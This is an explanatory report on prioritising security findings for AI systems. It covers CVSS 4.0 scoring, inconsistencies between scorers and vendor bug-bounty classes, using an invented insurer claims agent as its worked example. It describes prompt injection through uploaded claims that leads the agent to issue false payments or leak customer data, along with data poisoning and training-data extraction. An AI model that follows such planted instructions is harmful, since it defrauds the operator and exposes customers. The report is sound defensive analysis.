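# Prioritising Security Findings for AI Systems by Severity and Blast Radius

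## What is being ranked, and why scanner labels are not enough

Vulnerability management is the work of finding and removing security weaknesses in an organisation's computer systems. Teams learn of more weaknesses than they have time to remove, so much of the work is deciding which to fix first. Many teams rank them by the severity label, such as "critical" or "medium", that a scanning tool gives each one. Organisations that run AI systems inherit this practice along with the underlying servers and cloud accounts, but they also face a newer kind of weakness in how their models behave.

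Security teams rank findings, each of which records one weakness in one place. If forty servers run the same faulty library, the team has forty findings, although the public catalogue of known flaws lists the fault once, under one CVE number. Some findings record a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software or in a model's behaviour that an attacker can use. Others record a misconfiguration, which is a setting that leaves sound software open to attack, such as a cloud storage bucket that anyone can read. Tenable (2026), which sells software for ranking findings, says the entry points a team has to prioritise include misconfigurations and excessive permissions as well as CVEs.

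### Where findings come from

Cloud configuration scanners read a cloud account's settings through the provider's interfaces and check each one against a rule, such as that no bucket should be public. Software scanners list the packages on a machine and look up each version in a vulnerability database. Both usually look for matches without attempting an attack. In model testing, testers attack the system with hostile inputs, often hundreds of them, and count how many succeed, so the result is a success rate rather than a match or no match.

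The remaining findings come from outside researchers and customers, and this channel has become crowded. Since 26 October 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, have accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues and reserved their private channel for serious ones. Cornelißen reported in *100.000 CVEs* (2026) that the maintainer Daniel Stenberg blamed a wave of submissions, many from researchers using AI tools. More than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below "high" severity.

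The vendor of a configuration scanner normally sets the default severity label when it writes the rule, before the tool has read any particular customer's account. A software scanner usually takes its label from a CVSS score, a rating of technical severity from 0 to 10 that another organisation has assigned. Many scanners draw on the National Vulnerability Database, which the US standards institute NIST runs. NIST used to aim to add a severity score and a product list to every CVE, but since 15 April 2026 it has done so only for entries that meet its priority criteria (NIST, 2026). It lists the others without scheduling them for immediate analysis. If the organisation that submitted a CVE has already scored it, NIST no longer routinely adds its own score. A scanner may therefore lack a label because of NIST's workload, or show a submitter's score that NIST has not checked.

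### Severity, likelihood and blast radius

Even a complete and careful severity label covers only part of what a team needs to know. Severity is how bad the direct technical effect of a weakness would be if someone exploited it. Likelihood is the chance that someone will exploit it within a stated period, such as the next 30 days. Blast radius is everything an attacker could reach, change or disrupt after exploiting one weakness, with each item weighted by its value.

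Suppose two servers have the same flaw, which lets an attacker run commands on the machine. One server is exposed to the internet and holds a public price list. The other accepts connections only from inside the company, but it runs under an identity that can open the customer database. The severity is the same for both, but the likelihood of an attack is higher for the server on the internet, and the blast radius is far larger for the internal one. A team that sees only the label "critical" on both can't tell which to fix first.

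Vendors use "blast radius" in more than one sense, which causes confusion when their figures are quoted elsewhere. Tenable's *The Cloud and AI Velocity Trap* (2026) uses it for what an outside partner's account could reach inside a customer's cloud, and reports that 14% of organisations expose over three quarters of their cloud resources in this way. Orca Security's *2026 State of AI Security Report* (2026) uses it for the industry-wide reach of a flaw in langchain-core, a library for building agents, that would affect most production agent systems. The number of companies that share a library matters to its maintainers, but Tenable's sense is the useful one for a team ranking its own findings, because it describes how far an attacker can get within one organisation from one weakness.

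### What an attacker can reach in an AI system

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, which determine its answers. Competitors or criminals may want to copy them, and a weights file from elsewhere can carry an attack. Orca Security cites several cases from 2024 and 2025 in which models on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, contained malicious code, some of it in a file format that can run code when loaded. Training data shapes the weights, so anyone who can write to it may influence the next version of the model. Tenable warned in 2025 that training data can also contain real personal information.

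Many systems add a vector store, which holds documents the model can search when it answers. Software converts each document into a list of numbers, then retrieves the documents whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Orca Security found vector databases at 64% of the organisations in its sample that had adopted AI. Researchers have partly reconstructed original texts from such numbers, so leaking a vector store is nearly as serious as leaking the documents themselves. The store also increases the damage an attacker can do by tricking the model, because the model now has permission to read customer records or source code and can disclose them.

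An inference server loads the model's weights and answers requests. It is ordinary software and has CVEs. Agent tools are the functions an agent uses to act, such as a database query or a payment order. The server and the tools each run under a service role, an identity that determines what a program is allowed to read or change in the cloud. The system also includes logs of prompts and tool calls. Switching the logs off leaves investigators unable to reconstruct what happened, though it doesn't give an attacker a way in. An intruder who can alter the logs can hide their activity.

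Much of this would be familiar to anyone who has secured a web application. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) argues that AI has changed the speed and scale of cloud security but not its fundamentals, and that the fastest-growing risks are in the infrastructure underneath the models. Datadog has a commercial interest in this view because it sells monitoring and security tools for that infrastructure. The argument still holds for servers, roles and storage, but less well for the model itself.

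Data can alter a model's behaviour. False records in a training set can change how the model treats every later case, whereas a false record in a conventional database is usually just one wrong entry. In prompt injection, a running model takes a sentence in a document or web page as an instruction. One model can also serve many applications, so a poisoned training set may damage a chatbot and a fraud check at the same time, and the people who own the storage bucket that holds the data may not know who depends on it. An administrator can patch a faulty server by installing a corrected version, but no supplier offers a language model that is immune to prompt injection. The team therefore has to filter what the model reads or restrict what it can do, and some of the risk remains after the team closes the finding.

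### The volume of findings in 2026

By mid-November 2026, the organisations that assign identifiers to security flaws had recorded more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) takes this count from VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck says researchers found most of the new flaws with the help of AI. Cornelißen gives the count for 13 November as 100,222 and also cites a slightly lower one from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in 2025. NIST fully described nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, a record for the agency but well under half of either 2026 count.

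Attackers exploit few of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, or 1,363 entries in its catalogue of exploited flaws for 2026 so far. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), VulnCheck's analysis of the first half of the year, divides the number of flaws newly known to be exploited in that period by the number of CVEs published in it. Some of the exploited flaws were older, and attackers will first exploit some of the new ones next year, so the percentage is not the chance that attackers will ever exploit a newly published flaw.

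The number of attacks can rise even when the ratio stays steady. Garrity counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first six months. If VulnCheck counted the same way in November, attackers began exploiting another 868 in the four and a half months that followed. They do not seem to target flaws found with AI more than others. Of the 1,061 flaws that Garrity could attribute to AI-assisted discovery, 14 (1.3%) had confirmed attacks.

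No company runs all the products in a worldwide catalogue, so Datadog's figures are closer to what one team has in its queue. Among Datadog's customers, the median cloud workload had 4 open vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in February 2026 and 16 in November. That count covers flaws in third-party software libraries but not misconfigurations, which have no CVE and do not appear in VulnCheck's total either.

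The broadest recent survey of AI workloads is from Orca Security, which sells cloud security software. It covers more than 1,200 organisations that use Orca's platform in production, with data from the second quarter of 2026. Of those with AI packages installed, 81% had at least one known vulnerability. A public exploit, meaning working attack code that anyone can obtain, existed for 50.1% of the alerts. The average CVSS score across the AI packages was 8.79 out of 10, up from 6.9 in Orca's 2024 report. With an average that high, sorting by score leaves many findings tied near the top.

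Other numbers in the survey are easy to misread. Orca describes alerts with a public exploit as "actively exploitable", which means that an attacker could exploit them, but not that anyone has. It also reports that 99.9% of alerts with an available fix remain unpatched. If the data excludes alerts that customers have already resolved, that figure would be close to 100% no matter how many they fixed.

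Another claim is that 80% of organisations using SageMaker, Amazon's service for building and running models, keep all five of its insecure defaults. Orca's own summary, *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026), lists the five, including the lack of IMDSv2, the hardened version of the service that gives a cloud machine its credentials. Yet the full report puts SageMaker without IMDSv2 at 47.9%. Both figures can be right only if they are percentages of different things, such as organisations in one case and individual machines in the other.

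Orca's headline figures also lack a comparison with non-AI software. Tenable's *Cloud AI Risk Report 2025* (2025) found a critical vulnerability in 70% of cloud workloads with AI software, against 50% of those without. Tenable also has products to sell, and its figures predate the surge of 2026, but they suggest that AI workloads started from a worse position.

### An insurer's claims agent

An invented case lets us compare ranking methods on the same findings. An insurer runs a claims agent in its cloud account. Customers upload invoices, medical letters and photographs. The agent reads them, checks them against the customer's policy, and can issue a payment without involving a clerk. The security team has six findings to rank.

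| Finding | Weakness | Part affected | Source | Scanner label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Known remote code execution flaw, reachable only from inside the network | Inference server | Software scanner | Critical |
| F2 | Bucket that every identity in the account can write to | Training data | Configuration scanner | High |
| F3 | Role, shared by server and agent, that can read all databases and buckets | Service role | Configuration scanner | Medium |
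| F4 | Prompt injection through uploaded claims, successful in 12 of 100 tests | Model and agent tools | Model testing | None |
| F5 | Disabled logging of prompts and tool calls | Logs | Configuration scanner | Low |
| F6 | Notebook server open to the internet, in an empty test account | None in the claims system | Configuration scanner | Critical |

Remote code execution, the flaw in F1, lets an attacker run any commands they choose on someone else's machine. Garrity counted 28 exploited flaws in AI products in the first half of 2026. Intruders used two of them, in the agent-building tool Langflow, to get in, collect credentials, install cryptocurrency miners, and try to move on to other systems. F1 is the only one of the six findings with a CVE number, so it is the only one that could be among the year's 100,000 entries.

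F3 also has real counterparts. Tenable found that 18% of organisations had over-privileged roles that Amazon's AI services could assume. Such a role does nothing harmful by itself, so a scanner may well rate it medium. Its importance depends on what can use it, and in the insurer's account both the server in F1 and the agent in F4 run under the F3 role.

F4 has no label because no scanner produced it. The testers hid instructions in sample claims, and the agent followed them in 12 out of 100 cases. Their results are in a separate document, so F4 won't be ranked with the other findings unless someone copies it into the queue by hand. F6 is a web page where data scientists run code, and anyone on the internet can open it. The account behind it contains no data, models or route to the claims system.

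Sorted by scanner label, F1 and F6 come first, then F2 and F3, then F5. The team would spend its first hours on a server that outsiders cannot reach directly and a notebook that gives access to nothing else, while strangers kept uploading documents to an agent that can pay out money.

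## Scoring the technical severity of software flaws and misconfigurations

F1, the flaw in the insurer's inference server, is labelled "critical" because of its CVSS score. The current rules for that score are in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), published by FIRST, a US-based non-profit that supports computer incident response teams. An analyst, usually at the company that makes the software, chooses a value for each of eleven base metrics. The metrics describe the flaw itself, so their values should be the same for every customer.

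| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values, worst first | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | How far away the attacker can be | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | Network |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether the attacker must defeat a built-in defence | Low, High | Low |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | Whether success depends on conditions in the running system | None, Present | None |
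| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None, Low, High | None |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None, Passive, Active | None |
| VC, VI, VA | Loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system | High, Low, None | High for all three |
| SC, SI, SA | The same losses in subsequent systems | High, Low, None | None for all three |

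Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are easy to confuse. Attack Complexity is High if the attacker has to get past a defence, such as a secret key or the random placement of programs in memory. Attack Requirements covers obstacles that aren't security measures. For example, some flaws can be exploited only when two operations happen in the wrong order, so the attacker may have to try many times. CVSS 3.1, which many public scores still use, has a single metric for both.

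The last six metrics record damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to "subsequent" systems, meaning any others that the attacker harms through it. FIRST draws the boundary by function. For example, a database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of the speaker, so an analyst records damage to it under VC, VI and VA. Damage to a separate product goes under SC, SI and SA.

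F1 lets an attacker run any command on the server without logging in or needing another person to do anything. Analysts abbreviate the eleven choices in a string called a vector, which for F1 begins AV:N/AC:L. FIRST's calculator scores the full vector 9.3 out of 10, which is in the critical range (9.0 to 10.0). Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 low.

The attack vector is "Network" even for a server that outsiders cannot reach, because the flaw would work from anywhere that can send the server a request. The base metrics do not take any one customer's firewall into account.

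### How a vector becomes a number

Earlier versions of CVSS calculated scores from a formula that gave each value a numerical weight. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) recounts a 2018 criticism that the formula had no empirical or theoretical justification. For version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a ranking based on expert judgment. FIRST sorted some 15 million possible vectors into 270 sets of similar severity, asked experts to compare the sets, and put the sets in order. Experts also decided where each severity band should begin, so that the labels would stay compatible with version 3. FIRST then spread the sets in each band over the scores available there. Because the score reflects a position in a ranking, a flaw rated 8 is not twice as bad as one rated 4.

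To find the right set, the calculator sorts the metrics into six groups and gives each group a level, with 0 as the worst:

1. Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction
2. Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements
3. Damage to the vulnerable system
4. Damage to subsequent systems
5. Whether attackers already use the flaw
6. Damage to the vulnerable system, combined with how much the organisation depends on it

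F1 is at level 0 in every group except the fourth, where it is at level 2 because it harms no other system directly. The six levels form the code 000200, which has a score of 9.3 in FIRST's lookup table. The calculator deducts a little from the listed score if a vector is milder than the worst one in its set, but F1 needs no deduction.

### What the customer can adjust

The fifth and sixth groups depend on facts that the software maker doesn't have, so FIRST leaves them to the customer. The only threat metric, Exploit Maturity, has the values Attacked, Proof-of-Concept and Unreported. Environmental metrics include three security requirements, which record how badly the organisation would suffer from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. If the customer fills in nothing, the calculator scores the flaw as if attacks were under way and any loss would be catastrophic. F1's score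 of 9.3 depends on both assumptions.

The customer can also override any base metric with a "modified" version. Modified Attack Vector records F1's position inside the network. FIRST allows this metric to be changed from Network to Adjacent for systems on an isolated network with no access to or from the internet. That change lowers F1's score to 8.7, which is high rather than critical. If the team also finds that attack code is public but nobody has reported an attack, the score drops to 7.4.

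The insurer's server accepts connections only from inside the company's network, but it takes requests from an agent that reads files from strangers. If the server can also open connections to the internet, it doesn't meet FIRST's strict condition for isolation, and the team should leave the metric at Network.

Version 4.0 also has optional supplemental metrics, which never change the score. A software maker can use them to state, for example, whether attackers could automate the attack, how hard the fix is to apply, or whether one successful attack gives the attacker a lot (a central email server) or a little (a single email program).

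If an analyst scores F6, the open notebook server, like a software flaw, it gets the same vector as F1, because anyone can run code on it without a password and so control the machine. F6 therefore also gets 9.3, even though the test account is empty, because a base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all the places where people might run such a server.

The insurer can record that the test account is empty by setting all three security requirements to Low. This moves F6 into set 000201, which scores 9.0 in the lookup table. F6 is milder than the worst vector in that set, so the calculator deducts part of the one-point gap to the next set down in the impact group, which scores 8.0. It takes about half of that gap, averages it with the zeros from three other groups, and deducts the result, roughly 0.1. F6 ends at 8.9, still above F1 at 8.7. An analyst could also set the modified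 impact metrics to None, but that is hard to defend when an intruder would control the machine and could run up a large computing bill on it.

### Two scores for one flaw in NVIDIA Triton

NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is the kind of software F1 affects. In August 2025 the company disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-23319, that lets an attacker write outside the memory set aside for a request and possibly run code. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025) lists NVIDIA's own score of 8.1 (high). Six days after publication, the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) added its analysis and scored the flaw 9.8 (critical).

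The change history in *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, lists the CVSS 3.1 vectors from both NVIDIA and the NVD. They differ on only one of the eight metrics, Attack Complexity, which NVIDIA set to High and the NVD set to Low. In both vectors, the attack comes over the network, needs no privileges or user interaction, stays within one system, and causes a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

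NVIDIA's choice of High rather than Low attack complexity accounts for the whole gap. For these vectors, CVSS 3.1 adds an impact part to an exploitability part, which Intruder's *CVE-2025-23319* lists as 5.9 and 3.9 for the NVD's version. The weight is 0.77 for Low complexity and 0.44 for High, so NVIDIA's choice cuts the exploitability part to 2.2 and the total to 8.1.

Neither organisation gives its reason. News reports at the time described an attack that chained several Triton flaws to take control of the server, and NVIDIA may have counted the earlier steps as a complication. The public description of this flaw mentions only that the attacker sends a request, so an analyst relying on it alone would reasonably choose Low. Under version 4.0, both organisations would at least have had to state whether the obstacle was a defence or a condition of the running system.

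In a second case, the NVD and GitHub both rated a flaw High but gave it different scores. The flaw let vLLM, a program for serving language models, run code from a stranger's repository even when the user had switched that option off. According to Wiz's *CVE-2025-66448*, the NVD scored it 8.8 and GitHub, which issued the CVE, scored it 7.1. GitHub's vector, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) reproduces, has High attack complexity, Low privileges and required user interaction. At least two different vectors produce 8.8, so a reader can't tell from the score alone which of GitHub's choices the NVD rejected. A team should store the vector along with the score.

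Such comparisons will become rarer because NIST now usually relies on the issuer's score, though users can still email NIST to request a separate one. Unless someone does, a customer reading about the next Triton flaw may see only the maker's score.

### How often scorers disagree

Scoring disagreements like the one in the Triton case are common. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and the CVE's issuer scored under CVSS 3.1. For 194 of the 266 issuers (73%), the typical entry differed from the NVD's in at least one metric. In the paper's regression data, the final scores differed for 26,931 of 43,997 flaws (61%).

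Much of the disagreement over scores came from Attack Complexity, User Interaction and the impact metrics. The odds of disagreeing with the NVD on Attack Complexity were about four times as high for software makers as for other issuers. When makers and the NVD disagreed, the makers tended to score higher, by about 1.2 points, so NVIDIA's lower score is an exception.

Some differences are legitimate. A Linux distributor that switches on extra protection by default can correctly rate a flaw as less severe than the original project does. Others are harder to justify. Zhang and colleagues grouped Microsoft's entries with the same description, weakness type and product, and found that Microsoft's own vectors differed within 75 of the 159 groups. The researchers also asked two analysts who had built working attacks on runC, a program that runs software containers, to score the flaw they had used.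 The analysts decided that the attacker needed High privileges, whereas the NVD, Red Hat and Canonical had all chosen None.

Zhang and colleagues report an improvement after January 2025, with the share of issuers whose typical entry differs from the NVD's falling from 48% to 16%. But in both percentages, a flaw that the NVD never scored counts as an agreement. The percentage would therefore fall if the NVD scored fewer flaws, even if nobody's judgement had changed.

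Organisations may score flaws differently because they have different information, but people also disagree when they have the same information. Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 people who use CVSS at work and had each score four of eight flaws under version 3.1, giving them the same descriptions. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% chose Network as the Attack Vector and 30% chose Local. For a type of attack in which a website stores malicious code and runs it for every visitor, 58% decided that the victim had to take part, and most of the others decided that the victim didn't. On all five flaws tested for the Scope metric, which recorded whether the damage spread to other systems, people split about 60 to 40.

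Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their flaws again, and 68% changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) moved to another band. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often people chose the correct values. Consulting the documentation during scoring helped, but about 30% of the participants had never read it.

The researchers picked metrics and flaws that experts had already named as troublesome, so an average flaw probably causes less disagreement. Version 4.0 also replaced Scope with separate metrics for subsequent systems, and it classes most attacks through stored code as Passive interaction. But scoring was already inconsistent before version 3.1. In Holm and Afridi's study of version 2, cited by Wunder and colleagues, 38% of the evaluations by 384 participants fell in a different severity band from the NVD's.

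*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, reports a more favourable result. Eight people from universities and industry rated 25 threats using the CVSS 4.0 base metrics and ten factors from AIVSS, an extension of CVSS for AI agents. The researchers then calculated severity bands from these ratings. Pairs of raters' scores fell in the same band 92% of the time (95% confidence interval 85% to 98%). This figure is not corrected for chance, and if most of the threats belong in one band, raters will often match without reasoning alike. Two raters' scores can also fall in the same band even when the raters disagree on the underlying metrics.

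FIRST responds to critics that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it to measure risk. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst cases and urges customers to add threat and environmental metrics. Version 4.0 calls a base score alone CVSS-B and a score with both additions CVSS-BTE. In the 2023 survey, 59% of participants used CVSS to set priorities, but only 55% used the optional scores at all. Rapid7 (2023), a security vendor, attributed this neglect partly to the time and resources the optional metrics require.

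The answer is fair for F6, since nobody should read 9.3 as a forecast of loss. But it doesn't address the Chrome result, where trained people disagreed about severity itself. Environmental metrics won't resolve that disagreement either, because they require more judgements of the same kind from the same people. A half-point gap between two findings is too small to decide which one a team fixes first.

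### Rating misconfigurations that have no CVE

No software maker or public database has scored F2, F3 or F5. FIRST wrote CVSS for flaws in software, hardware and firmware, and analysts who also use it to score misconfigurations get mixed results.

F2 fits fairly well. An attacker with any identity in the insurer's account can write to the bucket of training data, so the privileges required are Low and the integrity impact is High. If the permission covers neither reading nor deleting, and only the claims model uses the data, the score is 7.1, which matches the scanner's "high". If a separate fraud model also trains on the bucket, FIRST's boundary rule makes that model a subsequent system, and the score rises. The analyst therefore has to find out which systems use the data before scoring the finding.

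CVSS is poorly suited to scoring F3, the role that can read every database and bucket. FIRST tells analysts to count only the access an attacker gains through the flaw. Someone who already controls the role gains no further access from its being too broad, so F3 on its own would score 0. Its effect belongs in the score of whatever runs under the role. The insurer can set F1's modified confidentiality impact on subsequent systems to High, because an attacker who takes over the server can read the databases through the role. With F1 at Adjacent, this raises its score from 8.7 back to 9.3, ahead of the empty notebook. However, High is the top value for confidentiality, so access to one sensitive database scores the same as access to all of them.

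FIRST's definition of integrity gives one basis for scoring F5, the disabled logs, since it includes cases where a user can deny having taken an important action because the system kept too few logs. Analysts must decide for themselves how severe that is, and people score such cases inconsistently. Wunder and colleagues' study included two weaknesses that help an attacker but cause no damage by themselves. One was a missing flag that would have protected a browser cookie, and 15 of 27 people put it in a different severity band when they scored it a second time. Under FIRST's rules, a weakness that causes no damage scores 0, but only 7% gave it that score the first time. One participant set the Attack Vector to Physical just to force the score down to "low".

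Cloud providers and scanner projects mostly use their own simpler scales. Amazon rates the severity of configuration rules in its Security Hub service by how hard a weakness would be for an attacker to exploit and how likely it is to lead to a compromise of the account or its resources. It doesn't consider how important the affected resource is to the customer. Prowler, an open-source scanner for cloud accounts, stores each check's severity label in a file beside the check's code.

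"High" is defensible for F2 under Amazon's criteria because an attacker needs a foothold in the account first but can then alter the data easily. Exploiting F3 also requires a foothold, in the server or the agent, and "medium" is reasonable if the rater considers only the role. Amazon treats a failure to collect forensic information as low severity because missing records don't lead directly to a compromise, which supports the scanner's "low" for F5. All three labels would stay the same if the bucket held test data and the databases were empty.

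In 2010, NIST published the Common Configuration Scoring System (CCSS), which adapts version 2 of CVSS to score configuration settings. It keeps the questions about access, difficulty and the three kinds of damage, and adds a distinction between active and passive exploitation. In active exploitation, an attacker uses the setting to do something, as with the writable bucket in F2 or the broad role in F3. In passive exploitation, the setting prevents something that ought to happen. NIST's example is a setting that stops a system from recording security events. CCSS can therefore score the missing log in F5 as an integrity impact without assuming that an attacker breaks in through it.

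## Rating flaws in model behaviour

An analyst can use CVSS to score F4, the prompt injection in uploaded claims, but some of CVSS's questions have no good answer for a flaw in how a model behaves. The same problem arises with data poisoning (tampering with training data, as F2 would allow) and training data extraction (an attacker getting a model to reveal records from its training data).

### Why CVSS fits these flaws badly

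An attack on F1 should work whenever the attacker sends the right request to the server, but an instruction hidden in a claim may work on one attempt and fail on the next. The closest CVSS metric, Attack Requirements, has only two values, so an injection that works 12% of the time gets the same score as one that works 60% of the time. Poisoning is uncertain too, because an attacker who adds false records can't know what the next model will learn from them. In an extraction attack, the model may make up a convincing customer record.

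The cause is also hard to locate. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection. *CWE 1427*, the copy published by Luxembourg's incident response centre, CIRCL, says that language models treat all instructions as legitimate and often cannot recognise malicious ones. *No CVE, No Problem*, an article by the security vendor Zafran, adds that the fault might be in the weights, the document search, the tool-calling logic, the dataset or the hosting configuration. Analysts who place the fault in different components will draw CVSS's boundary between the vulnerable system and subsequent systems differently, and may get different scores.

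The score depends mostly on what the application lets the model do. The first two rows below describe the same injection, hidden in a document that a user asks an assistant to read. The last two rows apply CVSS 4.0 to F4 under different assumptions. In all four cases the attack comes over the network, with Low attack complexity and no attack requirements.

| Case | Privileges required | User interaction | Damage to the vulnerable system | Damage to subsequent systems | Score |
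|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant without tools gives an inaccurate answer | None | Passive | Low for integrity | None | 5.3 |
| Agent with code tools gives the attacker full control of its own and other systems | None | Passive | High for all three kinds | High for all three kinds | 9.4 |
| F4, if the agent can only make false payments | Low | None | High for integrity | High for integrity | 8.3 |
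| F4, if it can also send customer data to the attacker | Low | None | High for confidentiality and integrity | High for confidentiality and integrity | 9.3 |

The gap between the first two rows widens if the team records that testers have demonstrated the injection but nobody has reported a real attack. The assistant's score then falls to 2.1 and the code agent's to 8.6.

F4 resembles the code agent much more closely. The attacker needs a customer account, so the privileges required are Low, but no employee has to do anything, because the agent reads and pays claims unattended. The agent's role can read every database (F3), but the attacker gains data only if the agent can send it somewhere the attacker can see, such as a letter to the claimant. F4 scores 9.3 if the agent can do this and 8.3 if it can't, and the testers' report may not cover this point. Requiring a clerk to approve each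 payment would also change the vector, because another person would then have to take part.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, reached a similar view of where the harm comes from. Version 0.8 of its AIVSS ranks ten risks of AI agents from most to least severe, based on expert judgment. Misuse of tools comes first, and manipulation of an agent's goals and instructions comes last. The two overlap, since attackers often manipulate an agent's instructions to make it misuse a tool.

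*Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, by the bug bounty company Intigriti, argues that CVSS is the right tool for many AI security findings but not for AI safety findings. The F4 scores partly support this. Once an analyst knows what the agent's tools can do, the impact metrics are no harder to fill in than for ordinary software. But CVSS has no place to record the success rate, so the team has to record it separately.

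### What 12 successes in 100 tests mean

The testers' 12% is an estimate from only 100 tests. If the tests were independent and each had the same chance of success, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 20%. A second team could run another 100 tests and count 9 or 16 successes without contradicting the first.

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* tries fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For F4 and 20 tries, this gives 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%.

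| Tries | If the true rate is 7% | If it is 12% | If it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 12% | 20% |
| 5 | 30% | 47% | 67% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 89% |
| 20 | 77% | 92% | 99% |

Even at the low end of the interval, someone who submits 20 claims will probably get one past the agent. The statement that F4 "fails 88% of the time" is accurate, but it would reassure only a company that limits how often a customer can submit a claim.

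The formula assumes the tries are independent, and they may not be. Suppose 12 of the testers' 100 documents always work and the other 88 never do. The total is still 12 successes, but an attacker who picks one of the documents at random and keeps resending it has only a 12% chance of ever succeeding. An attacker who knows which documents work will succeed the first time. Testers can distinguish this from a 12% success rate on every document by running each document several times, so their report should give the results per document as well as the total.

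If the agent's replies reveal why a claim failed, attackers may also improve with each attempt, making the true chance of success over 20 tries higher than 92%. Defenders can lower that chance by suspending an account after a suspicious claim, which prevents most of the 20 tries. The insurer would struggle to do this at present because its logs are off (F5). The success rate per try can also change if a supplier updates the model between tries.

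The testers also didn't draw their 100 documents at random from everything an attacker might write. The confidence interval therefore covers only sampling variation among documents like theirs, not the possibility that a more skilled attacker writes more effective ones.

### How AI companies classify such flaws

Companies that receive reports about their own models have had to decide which ones count as security flaws. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote guidance at Microsoft for sorting reports about machine learning, and Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) later announced severity classes. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes the reward programme for AI flaws that Google launched in October 2025. OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for safety and abuse problems on 25 March, alongside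 its existing security programme. Anthropic has published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to bypass its safeguards.

| Company | Counts as a flaw | Leaves out | What raises the class or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Injection that steals another user's data or takes privileged actions; poisoning; extraction of training data or of the model | Altered answers alone; extraction of the system prompt | No click needed; decisions that affect other people; confidential data |
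| Google | Changes to a victim's account or data; data theft; theft of model parameters; lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment | Prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment problems in themselves | Changing an account or data rather than reading it; flagship products |
| OpenAI | Text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and causes harm in at least half of attempts | Jailbreaks; general breaches of content policy | No classes in the announcement |
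| Anthropic | Jailbreaks that help attackers with hacking | Extraction of the system prompt | More capability, more kinds of task, less effort, easier discovery |

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic treats revealing it as a flaw, and Anthropic publishes its own.

Microsoft rates an injection by its effect and by how much the victim has to do. As of November 2024, an injection that steals another user's data, or takes privileged actions on that user's behalf, is Critical if the victim does nothing and Important if the victim has to click. If the attacker can only influence the model's answer, Microsoft treats the report as a content issue and assesses it separately. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions about other people or shows them its output directly, but Low if only the attacker sees the results.

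For training data, Microsoft rates severity by what the attacker learns and how sensitive the data is. Reconstructing a confidential record is Important, while learning only that the record was in the training set is Moderate. Both drop to Low for public data. Microsoft applies these classes only if the attacker can be sufficiently confident that the result is correct, which guards against counting records the model invented. The classes also cover only what an attacker infers by using the model. Microsoft rates reading the training data from an open storage account as an ordinary information leak.

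Under these rules, F4 comes close to Critical because it needs no click and the agent takes a privileged action when it pays. It doesn't fit exactly, since Microsoft's wording concerns actions on behalf of another user and the insurer's agent acts for the insurer. Poisoning through F2 would also be Critical, because the claims model makes decisions about other customers. However, Microsoft says it also considers ease of exploitation, and F2 requires an identity inside the insurer's account.

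Google's AI bug bounty programme most likely pays for the consequences of a prompt injection rather than the injection itself. That would explain why SecurityWeek reports that prompt injection is out of scope, while TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists it among the vulnerabilities covered. A researcher who only shows that Gemini follows a planted instruction has reported a content issue, but one who uses the instruction to alter a victim's account has found a flaw in the most serious of Google's eight categories. That category pays up to $20,000 for flagship products such as Search, and bonuses can raise a reward to $30,000. The top reward for a flaw that lets an attacker steal sensitive data is $15,000.

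OpenAI's 50% threshold would rule out F4, whose interval ends at about 20%. The threshold is sensible for a company that must reproduce each report before paying for it, but the insurer shouldn't use it to measure danger. At 12% per try, the attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% on the sixth claim. The testers' total may also include one document that works most of the time, and a researcher who found a document that worked that often on an OpenAI product could submit it.

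All three companies separate harmful actions from bad answers, for a practical reason. Google argues that a reward programme is the wrong format for content problems and asks users to report them inside its products, with details of the model and the context. Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025), in *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, object to this separation. They point out that an attacker can use one injection both to get past a content filter and to steal training data, and their taxonomy covers 25 categories of harmful content alongside technical attacks.

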